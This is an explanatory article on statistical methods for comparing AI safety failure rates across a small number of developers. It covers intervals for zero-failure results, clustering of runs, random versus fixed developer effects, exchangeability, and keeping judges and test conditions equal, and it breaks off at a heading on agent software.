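# Statistical methods for comparing safety properties across a few AI developers or model families

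## What is compared, and where the variation comes from

A safety test of an AI model usually produces a failure rate, the share of test runs in which the model does what the test forbids. A run is one attempt by one model at one prompt or task. Regulators, customers and researchers compare these rates across developers, the organisations that train the models, to learn whether one company's models misbehave more often than another's. Most statistical methods for comparing groups work best with many groups, but these comparisons involve only a few developers. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, assembled a panel of 41 model endpoints from only 12 developers. Medical statisticians have the same shortage of groups in trials that assign whole villages or clinics to a treatment, and some of the methods for comparing developers come from that work.

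### Five developers

The table is an illustration. Five invented developers took one safety test, with very different numbers of runs.

| Developer | Failures / runs | Failure rate | Standard error (percentage points) | Rate on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12/400 | 3.0% | 0.85 | −3.48 |
| B | 30/500 | 6.0% | 1.06 | −2.75 |
| C | 8/200 | 4.0% | 1.39 | −3.18 |
| D | 45/600 | 7.5% | 1.08 | −2.51 |
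| E | 0/15 | 0% | 0 (misleading) | no finite value |

E has no failures, but it has only 15 runs. An evaluator needs to work out what can be said about E from that result, and whether the other four differ by more than chance would produce.

### Rates, intervals and the case of no failures

An observed failure rate estimates the true rate, which is the share of failures in an endless series of such runs. The standard error measures how far the estimate typically lands from the true rate. If the runs are independent, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. For A, that is √(0.03 × 0.97/400), or 0.85 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives a 95% confidence interval, which for A runs from 1.3% to 4.7%. The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would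 contain the true rate.

The formula fails for E. Because p is zero, the standard error is also zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, even though E had only 15 runs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, criticise the formula for this and show by simulation that it also fails in less obvious ways. On tests of 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which has a slightly longer formula but keeps a sensible width when p is zero. For E, it runs from 0% to 20%.

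If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set that chance equal to 5% and solve for p, which gives an exact upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For E's 15 runs the limit is 18%, so seeing no failures is compatible with a true rate more than twice the 7.5% observed for D, the highest in the table. The common shortcut, 3/n, does not apply to E because it needs more than 30 observations, according to the medical guidance in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*. The same guidance recommends considering how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, which no interval can show.

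Bayesian methods assign probabilities to possible values of the true rate. They start from a prior, the probability distribution for the unknown rate before anyone uses the test data, and combine it with the data to obtain a posterior, the distribution afterwards. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. Unlike with a confidence interval, one can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it, given the prior and the model. Under a prior that treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, E's posterior has a mean of 5.9% and a 95% credible interval from 0.2% to 20.6%. That mean depends considerably on the prior because there are only 15 runs.

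Among the other four, D has the highest rate and A the lowest, a difference of 4.5 points. The standard error of a difference between two independent rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here 1.37 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.8 to 7.2 points. A difference that large is hard to explain by chance in the individual runs, although choosing the highest and lowest rates after seeing the results exaggerates it somewhat.

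With fewer runs, even a wide gap may not be statistically significant. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) ran ten safety evaluations on each model and found a 34-point gap between the highest and lowest mean scores, yet no model differed significantly from the others after correction for multiple comparisons. According to the paper, a larger evaluation set should make the differences detectable. That may be right, but when each mean rests on only ten results, the best and worst of 20 models will differ by some margin through chance alone.

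### Runs, prompts, models and developers

The interval for the gap between A and D assumed that all runs are independent, but they rarely are. Evaluators often run the same prompt several times, and answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the total variance of a score into variation between questions in the model's expected score and variation between repeated answers to the same question. Repeating a prompt averages away only the variation between answers.

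*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both parts for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so the repeats added little. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Treating all 495 runs of a model as independent made the interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems.

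That result follows from the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates a variance. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per cluster and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of total variance that lies between clusters. Zhou and colleagues found a median ρ of 0.744, so five runs per problem gave a design effect of about 4 and a standard error twice the naive one. If A's 400 runs were five runs on each of 80 prompts, with the same correlation, its standard error would be 1.7 points instead of 0.85. If D's runs had the same structure, the interval for the gap between A and D would run from −0.9 to 9.9 points and include zero (author's calculation). Coding problems at one sampling temperature are only a rough guide to safety prompts, but correcting for this clustering would clearly widen the interval.

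Whether the choice of prompts counts as a source of error depends on the claim. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. An evaluator who cares only about the fixed questions need not count the choice of prompts as a source of error, and the naive interval is then too wide. Zhou and colleagues estimate that it is about twice as wide as it should be on their benchmark. Most safety claims concern how a model behaves on prompts beyond the test, so the wider universe is usually the relevant one.

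Prompts may also come in groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew 100 mathematics problems either from 100 templates or from ten templates with ten variants each. Across draws, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten. Intervals calculated without accounting for the templates had almost the same width in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the true score about half the time.

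Prompts and models are crossed when every model receives every prompt. A hard prompt then raises the failure rate of many models at once, and this shared effect cancels when an evaluator subtracts one model's rate from another's. If A and D answered the same prompts, the interval for their gap would be narrower than the calculation above implies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows how large the shared effect can be. On questions asking for rough numerical estimates, the errors of two different models on the same question correlated at 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model.

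Each model, by contrast, belongs to one developer. Models from one company may share training data, safety training and policies, which is why we might expect a developer effect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect support. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by 6.6 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2.2 on another, after adjustment for other features of the models. In a smaller résumé-screening task, the estimated company effect was not distinguishable from zero. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* likewise found no distinguishable extra correlation within families. Both studies measure shared mistakes rather than failure rates, and two models could have the same failure rate while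 failing on different prompts.

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot and counted the responses that violated medical ethics. Claude models had an average violation rate of 13.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points between models; GPT models averaged 36.9%, with a standard deviation of 21.1 points. If responses are independent, the standard error of a single model's rate over 270 responses is at most 3 points (author's calculation), so most of the spread within the GPT family reflects real differences between models on these instructions. A single developer can also have model families with different rates; Google's Gemini models averaged 28.0% and its Gemma models 64.4%.

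### The reference model

A statistical model can hold all of these layers at once. It works on the logit scale, the logarithm of the odds: logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). A rate of 5% has odds of 0.05 to 0.95 and a logit of −2.94; a rate of 50% has a logit of 0. Rates cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, whereas logits have no limits, so effects can be added on this scale without producing an impossible rate. In words, the model is

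logit(failure rate) = average + developer effect + model effect + prompt effect

and in symbols, for developer j, its model k and prompt i,

logit(pⱼₖᵢ) = μ + aⱼ + bⱼₖ + cᵢ

Each run then fails with probability pⱼₖᵢ. The developer effects aⱼ vary around zero with standard deviation τ (tau), the between-developer SD. The model effects bⱼₖ vary around zero with standard deviation ω (omega), the within-developer SD. The prompt effects cᵢ have standard deviation σ (sigma). The developer effects are random effects because they are treated as draws from a common distribution. Fixed effects would instead give each developer a separate parameter, with no assumption that developers resemble one another.

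If μ = −2.94, τ = 0.5, and the model and prompt effects are zero, a developer one standard deviation (τ) above the average has a failure rate of 8.0%, and a developer one standard deviation below has 3.1%. These are rates on a typical prompt. If prompts differ widely in difficulty, the average over all prompts is higher.

Published methods come close to this structure. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, models pass-or-fail results on the logit scale with nested layers and lists model families and developers as a possible layer. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random draws but gives each model a fixed effect, because evaluators usually choose models deliberately. It also includes interactions, such as an item that is hard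 for one model and easy for another. The reference model omits them for simplicity, but an evaluator who suspects that developers have different weaknesses should add them.

The totals in the five-developer table are not enough to fit the whole statistical model, because they don't show whether A's 400 runs came from, say, one AI model or four. If each developer contributes only one model, no analysis of that test can separate aⱼ from bⱼₖ, so a developer with one unusually bad release can't be distinguished from one with a bad record.

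There are three ways to estimate E's failure rate. No pooling estimates each developer's rate from its own runs alone, which leaves E at 0%. Complete pooling assumes that all developers share one rate, here 95 failures in 1,715 runs, or 5.5%. Partial pooling combines E's runs with the other developers' runs, weighted by how informative each is, so the estimate falls between the other two.

### Why more runs do not replace developers

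Suppose an evaluator tests J developers, with K models each and n runs per model, and wants the average failure rate of developers in general. With τ and ω in percentage points and the prompt layer set aside, the variance of that average is

(τ² + ω²/K + s²/(Kn)) / J

where s² is the variance of a single run. More runs shrink only the last term in the bracket. As an illustration, take four developers with three models each, a failure rate of 5%, τ = 2 points and ω = 3 points. With 100 runs per model, 1,200 in all, the standard error of the average is 1.46 points. Raising the total to 120,000 runs brings it down to 1.32. Eight developers at the original 100 runs per model, 2,400 in all, would bring it to 1.04.

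Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, worked out the same limit for medicine. Their example is a breastfeeding-support trial with 20 midwifery teams in each arm. At an intraclass correlation of 0.07, the trial could not reliably detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%, however many mothers each team enrolled. The smallest detectable rise was about 12 percentage points. The limit is stricter with fewer clusters. According to *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, a trial with five clusters per arm cannot have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation once the intraclass correlation exceeds 0.079, even with infinitely large clusters.

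The number of developers in each group limits how much independent evidence a comparison between groups can provide. Nakao and Takemoto report a median failure rate of 23.7% for 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for 46 open-weight ones (p < 0.0001). Their test counts every model as a separate observation, but the 26 proprietary models come from only three companies, so the p-value overstates the evidence. The gap is large enough that it may well survive a proper correction.

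The shortage matters most for τ. With four developers, this standard deviation has to be estimated from only four deviations from the average, however precisely each is measured. Extra runs help an evaluator who asks only about the named models, because they make the estimate of each model's rate more precise. They help much less with estimating how much developers differ in general, or with deciding how much the records of developers A to D should count in judging developer E. In a further analysis of 12,150 responses from 45 open-weight models in four families, Nakao and Takemoto estimated the variance between families at zero after accounting for model size and release date. They call the estimate "suggestive rather than conclusive".

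## Choosing the question, and fixed or random developer effects

An evaluator can use one set of test results to ask how the tested models will behave on new prompts, how a named developer's next model will behave, or how a model from an untested developer will behave. A hospital about to install a particular model needs to know how that model will behave. A company signing a three-year contract with one developer also needs to know about the developer's future models, and a regulator drafting rules for future entrants needs to know about developers that have not been tested. The uncertainty differs greatly between these cases and determines how the evaluator should treat the developer effects.

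### Which variances enter each question

In the reference model, a tested model keeps its developer and model effects on new prompts, so neither τ nor ω adds uncertainty. The only remaining error comes from the limited number of prompts and runs, and more testing reduces it. A named developer's next model keeps the developer effect but has a new model effect, with variance ω². A model from an untested developer also has a new developer effect, so the variance is τ² + ω².

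Suppose the average rate is 5% (a logit of −2.94), τ and ω are both 0.5 on the logit scale, and the evaluator knows all three values exactly. With 95% probability, the next model from an average developer has a logit within 1.96 × 0.5 = 0.98 of −2.94, or a failure rate between 1.9% and 12.3%. For an untested developer's model, the standard deviation is √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71 and the range is 1.3% to 17.4%. The table compares these ranges with those for a tested model that failed on 5% of its prompts, with one run per prompt.

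| What the evaluator wants to know (illustration) | Variance on the logit scale | 95% range for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model on new prompts, after 400 prompts | 0.053 | 3.2% to 7.6% |
| Tested model on new prompts, after 4,000 prompts | 0.005 | 4.4% to 5.7% |
| Next model of an average developer | ω² = 0.25 | 1.9% to 12.3% |
| Model from an untested developer | τ² + ω² = 0.50 | 1.3% to 17.4% |

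Ten times as many prompts narrow the range for the tested model considerably, but they do nothing for the last two rows.

In practice, nobody knows these values exactly. If an evaluator estimates a developer's average from three precisely measured models, without using other developers' data, the estimate has a variance of ω²/3, which widens the range for the developer's next model to 1.7–14.0%.

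The range for an untested developer widens much more. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, faced the same problem when combining medical studies. They distinguish inference about the average effect from inference about the whole distribution of effects, and suggest that analyses often fail to provide the key results. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the usual prediction interval for a new study as

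estimated average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the average and t comes from a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, for k studies. The t distribution is an ad hoc allowance for the fact that analysts have to estimate τ.

Suppose an evaluator has tested five developers, with one precisely measured model each, and their logits have a mean of −2.94 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The standard error of the average is 0.32 and t is 3.18, so the interval for a sixth developer's model runs from 0.4% to 38%. That is too wide to be much use to a regulator. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* also cautions that intervals of this kind can have the right coverage on average and still mislead in a particular case.

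How well a developer's past models predict its next one depends on ω. In Nakao and Takemoto's hospital-robot test, the spread between models corresponds to an ω of roughly 0.5 for Claude models and 0.9 for GPT models on the logit scale (author's calculation). If ω were 0.9 and a developer's models averaged a 5% failure rate, its next model would have a failure rate between about 0.9% and 24%.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of safety behaviour in language models, reaches the more optimistic conclusion that a single model is reasonably representative of others with the same lineage of safety training. Between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate on the toxic-language benchmark ToxiGen rose only from 6.62% to 8.61%, and the rate of unsafe output stayed below 0.12%. This evidence is fairly thin. With so few generations per family, the statistical tests did not reach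 significance (p = 0.07 for refusals and 0.14 for unsafe output). Rates this close to zero also leave little room for variation in percentage points. A rise from 0.01% to 0.12% would be only 0.11 percentage points, but a change of 2.5 on the logit scale, five times the ω in the illustration.

### What the NIST report covers

NIST's guidance report, NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. It estimates generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, the class that includes the reference model, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

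On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averages, but with narrower confidence intervals. The mixed models require more assumptions, although NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check them. The choice of target can change a conclusion, because two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

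The mixed models also split the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy task, their results on the table task were more consistent on the same question but varied more between questions. For a safety test, this breakdown helps an evaluator decide whether to add prompts or repeat the existing ones.

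The question difficulties in these statistical models are random effects. NIST's summary does not specify whether the effects of the 22 language models are fixed or random. Either way, both accuracy measures describe particular language models, so the framework addresses how the tested models behave on new prompts. Predicting how a developer's next model behaves would require ω, and predicting how a new developer's model behaves would also require τ.

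### What "fixed" and "random" mean

With fixed effects, each developer effect aⱼ is a separate unknown constant, and the model needs one constraint, such as making the effects sum to zero. Otherwise, raising μ and lowering every aⱼ by the same amount would leave all the failure rates unchanged. With random effects, the analyst assumes that

aⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

and estimates τ from the data. The model then pulls each developer's estimate towards the average.

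Fixed effects are the limit of random effects as τ goes to infinity. In a simple version of the model, a developer's own data receive the weight τ²/(τ² + v), where v is the sampling variance of that developer's estimate, and the average across developers receives the rest. As τ grows, this weight approaches 1, which is no pooling. When τ is zero, the weight is zero, which is complete pooling. Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, observes that classical regression allows only these two extremes, since an analyst must either include a set of group effects with no shrinkage or leave them out.

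The choice between fixed and random effects matters for Developer E, which had no failures in 15 runs. In a logistic regression with fixed effects, the fit keeps improving as E's effect decreases, so the estimate on the logit scale is minus infinity. With random effects, the distribution of the other developers' effects keeps E's estimate finite.

Statisticians also use the two words in other ways. Gelman collects five definitions and shows that they conflict. Under these definitions, an effect counts as random if:

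- it varies between groups, instead of being the same for all of them;
- the researcher is interested in the wider population, not in these groups for their own sake;
- the groups are a small part of their population;
- the researcher assumes that the effect is a realised value of a random variable;
- the researcher estimates it with shrinkage.

Suppose an evaluator tests all five companies that a law covers, wants to know each company's rate, and estimates the rates with partial pooling. The developer effects are fixed under the definitions based on interest and on population, but random under the one based on shrinkage. Gelman prefers to call effects "constant" or "varying". For someone reading a published comparison, the distribution the analysts assumed for developers is more useful to know than whether they called the effects fixed or random.

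Evaluators of language models use both fixed and random effects. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbot safety with delusional and distressed users, gives each language model a fixed effect and treats user personas and conversations as random. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) uses random effects for providers, brands, languages and prompts so that it can report each one's share of the total variance.

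Using random effects does not by itself justify conclusions about untested models. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) analysed six models with both fixed and random effects, and the main results had the same direction and significance. The paper still limits its conclusions to those six models and describes its estimates of the variance between models as "indicative rather than precise". *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages bias a model's judgements, used random effects for 12 models from five providers. Differences between models accounted for only 2.6% of the variance, but the author still declines to extrapolate to untested model families. This seems right, because the analysis did not model the five providers as a separate level.

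### The tested developers and a wider population

Gelman distinguishes two standard deviations for the effects of groups, which here are developers. The finite-population standard deviation, s, describes the spread among the developers being compared. The superpopulation standard deviation, τ in the reference model, describes the spread of the distribution from which a new developer would come.

Suppose that endless testing confirmed the observed rates of developers A to D exactly. The standard deviation of their logits, s, would then be known to be 0.43, but a 95% confidence interval for τ would still run from 0.24 to 1.6 if developer effects follow a normal distribution. Gelman notes that data on only two groups may give accurate estimates for both but little information about any others. With two developers, the interval for τ would run from about 0.45 to 32 times s (author's calculation).

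The distinction matters most when the tested developers are nearly all that exist. A regulator that has tested all five companies its rules cover can use s to describe how much they differ, and more runs will make that description more precise. This description does not require τ, although a forecast about new entrants would. In *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"* (2005), Gelman acknowledges that a superpopulation variance is inherently hard to estimate from only five groups.

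The evaluator does not have to fit a different model for each purpose. Gelman imagines five medical treatments that researchers believe to be the only ones, until they learn that many others exist. In his approach, the discovery doesn't change the estimates for the five treatments or either standard deviation, but the superpopulation standard deviation now has a use. An evaluator could likewise fit one model to five developers, then report s to someone who cares only about those five and a prediction based on τ to someone who expects a sixth.

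Zaslavsky (2005), in *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"*, doubts that s is often worth reporting. He argues that people who care about a specific set of units usually want differences and rankings that can guide action. People who want a general law, he adds, tend to imagine a larger population even if they have data on every unit, as economists often do with the 50 US states. Both arguments apply to developers. A buyer choosing between five companies wants to know how those companies differ, and a claim such as "companies that publish their model weights have higher failure rates" is about more than the companies that exist this year.

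Developers release new models even if the set of companies stays fixed. Predicting the next model from a tested developer requires ω, the spread within developers, and the data contain more information about ω than about τ, the spread between developers. Five developers with four models each provide 15 degrees of freedom for ω, three from each developer, but only four for τ. This count assumes that all developers share the same ω. The values of roughly 0.5 for the Claude models and 0.9 for the GPT models give some reason to doubt that. Estimating ω separately for each developer would avoid the assumption, but each estimate would have only three degrees of freedom.

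### Does a random effect need at least five groups?

A common rule is to use random effects only when there are at least five groups, and fixed effects otherwise. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, found thresholds of five or eight groups in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology, and knew of no systematic analysis behind any of them. Under the sociology threshold, almost no comparison of AI developers could use random effects.

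Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, tested the rule by simulation. He simulated trees whose height depended on sunlight, the number of carnivores and the site. He used 3, 5 or 10 sites and 30, 60 or 120 trees in total, distributed unevenly between the sites. For each of the nine combinations, he generated 10,000 datasets and analysed each one twice, once with fixed site effects and once with random site effects.

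The estimates for sunlight and carnivores were about equally good under both methods. The 95% confidence intervals generally contained the true value about 95% of the time. Coverage was somewhat lower with random effects, particularly with only 30 trees, but depended little on the number of sites. The estimated variance between sites, however, was too low on average, and the error was larger with fewer sites and fewer trees. Gomes concludes that fewer than five groups may be acceptable when the groups are not themselves of interest, and he considers a hard cutoff at five arbitrary.

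Oberpriller and colleagues simulated the height of plants on two to eight mountains, with an average of 200 plants per mountain and 5,000 datasets for each case. They measured the type I error rate, which is how often an analysis finds an effect of temperature that does not exist. It should be 5%. When temperature had the same effect on every mountain, correctly specified models with fixed or random effects had an error rate of 5% for every number of mountains tested. The power to detect a real effect rose from 90% with two mountains to 100% with five or more.

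The choice between fixed and random effects mattered more when the effect of temperature varied between mountains. Ignoring the mountains produced type I error rates of about 20% when the variation was small and 80% when it was larger. With random effects, the error rate depended on whether the fit was singular, meaning the software had estimated a variance of exactly zero (or a correlation close to −1 or 1). In the case the paper examines most closely, singular fits had an error rate of around 10%, whereas the other fits had rates of 1% with two mountains and 3% with eight. Singular fits were very common with few mountains. The paper recommends starting with random effects whatever the number of groups, switching to fixed effects after a singular fit, and designing studies with at least eight groups where possible.

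The results support using random effects when differences between developers are a nuisance. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new system prompt reduces failures, and runs every model with and without it. The prompt varies within each developer, just as sunlight and temperature varied within each site or mountain. The evaluator only needs to account for the similarity between runs from the same developer. If the new prompt may help some developers' models more than others, the analysis should let its effect vary by developer too, as in the harder case that Oberpriller and colleagues studied.

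The simulations are much less reassuring when the developers themselves are the object of study, because an evaluator who wants to know how much developers differ needs the variance that both studies found hard to estimate. Oberpriller and colleagues say that their advice applies only to analysts who are not interested in the individual groups. Both studies also simulated continuous measurements, whereas safety tests record passes and failures. Gomes lists models for pass/fail data among the subjects that need more work.

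If the fit is singular, meaning that the software estimates τ at zero, partial pooling becomes complete pooling and every developer receives the same average, as though the data had shown them to be identical. Nakao and Takemoto's estimate of zero variance between four model families may be an example. Gelman warns that fixing an uncertain variance at zero makes the group estimates look more precise than they are. Switching to fixed effects avoids that error but loses the benefit of pooling for developers with few runs. A prior on τ that keeps the estimate above zero is often better.

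According to Bolker (2015), in *Linear and generalized linear mixed models*, random effects are especially useful when there are many groups, relatively little data on each, and uneven sampling. Safety comparisons often have uneven sampling, and they have little data on developers like E, but they don't have many groups. For developers A to D, with 200 to 600 runs each, fixed and random effects would give fairly similar estimates unless τ is very small. For E, the two estimates would differ sharply, and the random-effects estimate would depend heavily on τ.

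### Are the developers exchangeable?

Random effects in their basic form assume that developers are exchangeable, meaning that before the test the evaluator knows nothing that suggests which of them will have higher rates. Formally, swapping the developers' names would leave the prior probabilities unchanged. Because the assumption is about the evaluator's knowledge, it can fail when the evaluator learns something new about a company. It does not require the developers to be similar or randomly chosen.

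Predictions for new groups depend on the same assumption. *Mortality Rates Among Hospitalized Patients With COVID-19 Infection*, a Bayesian reanalysis of drug trials, states that its predictions apply to a new study population that is exchangeable with those already studied. Under the same condition, an AI researcher would not, for example, use data from five large laboratories to predict the failure rate of a two-person start-up.

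Known differences between developers are the most obvious threat to exchangeability. In Nakao and Takemoto's test, the gap between the median failure rates of proprietary and open-weight models is 2.2 on the logit scale, more than four times the τ of 0.5 in the illustration (author's calculation). An evaluator who had seen those results would not regard an open-weight developer and a proprietary one as exchangeable on a similar test. If A to D were proprietary and E open-weight, pulling E's estimate towards the average of the other four would probably make E look too safe. Differences in model size can cause the same problem.

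Distillation, which means training one model on another model's outputs, could break exchangeability less visibly. If developer C trained its models on D's outputs, C's models might inherit some of D's weaknesses, and D's results would then be more informative about C than about A. The five developers would also provide less evidence than five independent ones. For example, if two of the five developer effects have a correlation of 0.8 and the rest are independent, the average of all five is only as precise as an average of 3.8 independent developers. An evaluator who knows about such a link can include the correlation in the statistical model, or check the results by treating the two developers as one cluster. An undisclosed link is harder to handle because five failure rates are far too few to reveal it.

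Models' errors can be correlated without violating the exchangeability assumption. The prompt effect in the reference model accounts for prompts that are hard for every model, and an interaction between developer and prompt can represent the extra similarity that Kim and colleagues found within companies. Developers remain exchangeable if every pair is equally closely related, but not if an evaluator knows that some pairs are more closely related than others.

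### Predictors, group means and their limits

The usual remedy for known differences is to put them in the model as predictors. If zⱼ is 1 for an open-weight developer and 0 for a proprietary one, the developer effect becomes

aⱼ = γzⱼ + uⱼ, with uⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

where γ is the average difference between the two kinds of developer. Exchangeability now has to hold only for uⱼ, the part that openness does not explain, and τ describes the spread that remains. In his rejoinder, Gelman describes doing this with election polls. He first treated the US states as exchangeable and then added the region of the country as a predictor.

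The remedy requires random effects. With fixed effects, each developer has its own parameter, and these parameters absorb every difference between open-weight and proprietary developers, so the model cannot estimate γ separately.

Random effects can also bias the estimated effect of a predictor that varies between the models of one developer, such as size, because they assume that developer effects are unrelated to the predictor. If developers with larger models also invest more in safety training, this assumption is false, and the estimated effect of size includes some of the effect of the training. In a hypothetical example, developer P has models with 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, with logits of −2.0 and −2.5. Developer Q has models with 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters, with logits of −3.5 and −4.0. Within each developer, a tenfold increase in size lowers the logit by 0.5.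 A regression that ignores the developers estimates a reduction of 1.0, and a random-effects model estimates one between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on its estimate of τ.

The economist Yair Mundlak's solution is to add each group's average of the predictor to the regression. The regression then has one coefficient for a model's size relative to its developer's average and another for the developer's average. In the illustration, the within-developer coefficient is −0.5 and the between-developer coefficient is −1.5. The within-developer coefficient is the better guide to what happens when one developer builds a larger model. The between-developer coefficient mixes the effect of size with everything else that distinguishes Q from P, including any difference in safety training. Fixed effects would also give −0.5 within developers, but would not estimate the between-developer coefficient.

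With five developers, neither remedy helps much, because a developer-level predictor has only five data points. Estimating an average and the effect of one predictor leaves three degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the estimate. A second predictor raises that multiplier to 4.30, and a third raises it to 12.7. With four predictors, the model fits all five developers perfectly and τ cannot be estimated. Mundlak's group means count towards this limit, since each is a developer-level predictor.

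Bryan and Jenkins (2016), in *Multilevel modelling of country effects*, used simulations to show the same imbalance in surveys that cover many people in few countries. Analysts can reliably estimate the effects of individual characteristics, but their estimates of parameters summarising country effects are likely to be unreliable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared four AI models from three families and found that the one with the most consistent responses to harmful prompts also had the lowest refusal rate. The paper cautions that this pattern may only reflect differences between families. With four models, a correlation of 0.94 would not be significant at the 5% level, and with five the threshold is 0.88 (author's calculation).

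An evaluator with five developers should therefore use at most one developer-level predictor and choose it before seeing the results. If only one of the five is open-weight, openness can't be that predictor. Its coefficient would be the difference between that company and the other four, and no statistical method could separate the effect of openness from that of anything else distinctive about the company.

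## Planning a comparable test and dividing the runs

In the reference model, the developer effect aⱼ includes everything that consistently separates one developer's results from another's, including differences in how the evaluator ran the test. If one company's models were graded by a stricter judge or run in different software, the effect of that difference becomes part of aⱼ. No later analysis can remove it unless some models ran under both conditions.

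### What has to be equal

| Condition | What an evaluator can do | What stays inseparable from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Give every model the same prompts, or link two tests through models that took both | Weaknesses on particular kinds of prompt |
| Judge | Use the same judges and instructions throughout, and check a sample by hand | Without human labels, judge errors that depend on a company's style of answering |
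| Agent software | Run every model in at least one shared program | Software that runs only the company's own models |
| Access path | Use the same kind of account and record filter blocks separately | Filters that no customer can switch off |
| Model tier | Compare models of similar price or size | Tiers that only one company offers |
| Release date | Test in the same weeks, and adjust for date if the companies' dates overlap | Date, if all of one company's models are newer |

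In many safety tests, a language model judges whether each response counts as a failure. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the responses under 12 differently worded instructions that shared one definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%.

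The judge's error doesn't cancel when the evaluator subtracts one model's failure rate from another's, as it mostly would if the judge were equally strict with every model. On the same responses, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the tested models, failed more often than GPT-4.1 by 1.6 points under one wording and by 16.7 points under another. Converting the rates to logits doesn't fix this, since the wording moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 by up to 1.7 and GPT-4.1 by only 0.5 (author's calculation). Most of the instability came from requests involving copyright, where the overall failure rate moved by 39.6 points, compared with 5.4 points or less in every other category. An evaluator could therefore report copyright separately. Zhang had no human labels and so can't say which wording was right.

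Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, are more optimistic about judges. In their tests, an auditor model plays the user over several turns and a judge grades the conversation. They measured each factor's share of the variance with the other factors set aside, so the shares need not add up to one. The shares were 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. They argue that judges disagree mostly about the absolute level of the scores, and that this disagreement largely cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's, although they did not measure how much. The auditor's influence does not cancel in the same way. Their strongest auditor pushed even the safe models towards failure, and the differences between those models collapsed. The tested models in this part of the study were all variants of Qwen3.5, so Zhang's six models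 from six companies are the better guide to comparisons between developers.

Averaging scores from several judges improves rankings more than it improves absolute scores. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026), models from seven companies scored 1,946 earnings calls on 13 measures. Averaging all seven models' scores gave reliable rankings on ten measures, but reliable absolute scores on only five. Financial texts are very different from safety tests, but an evaluator would face the same problem when checking whether a developer's rate exceeds a fixed limit.

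### Agent software and access

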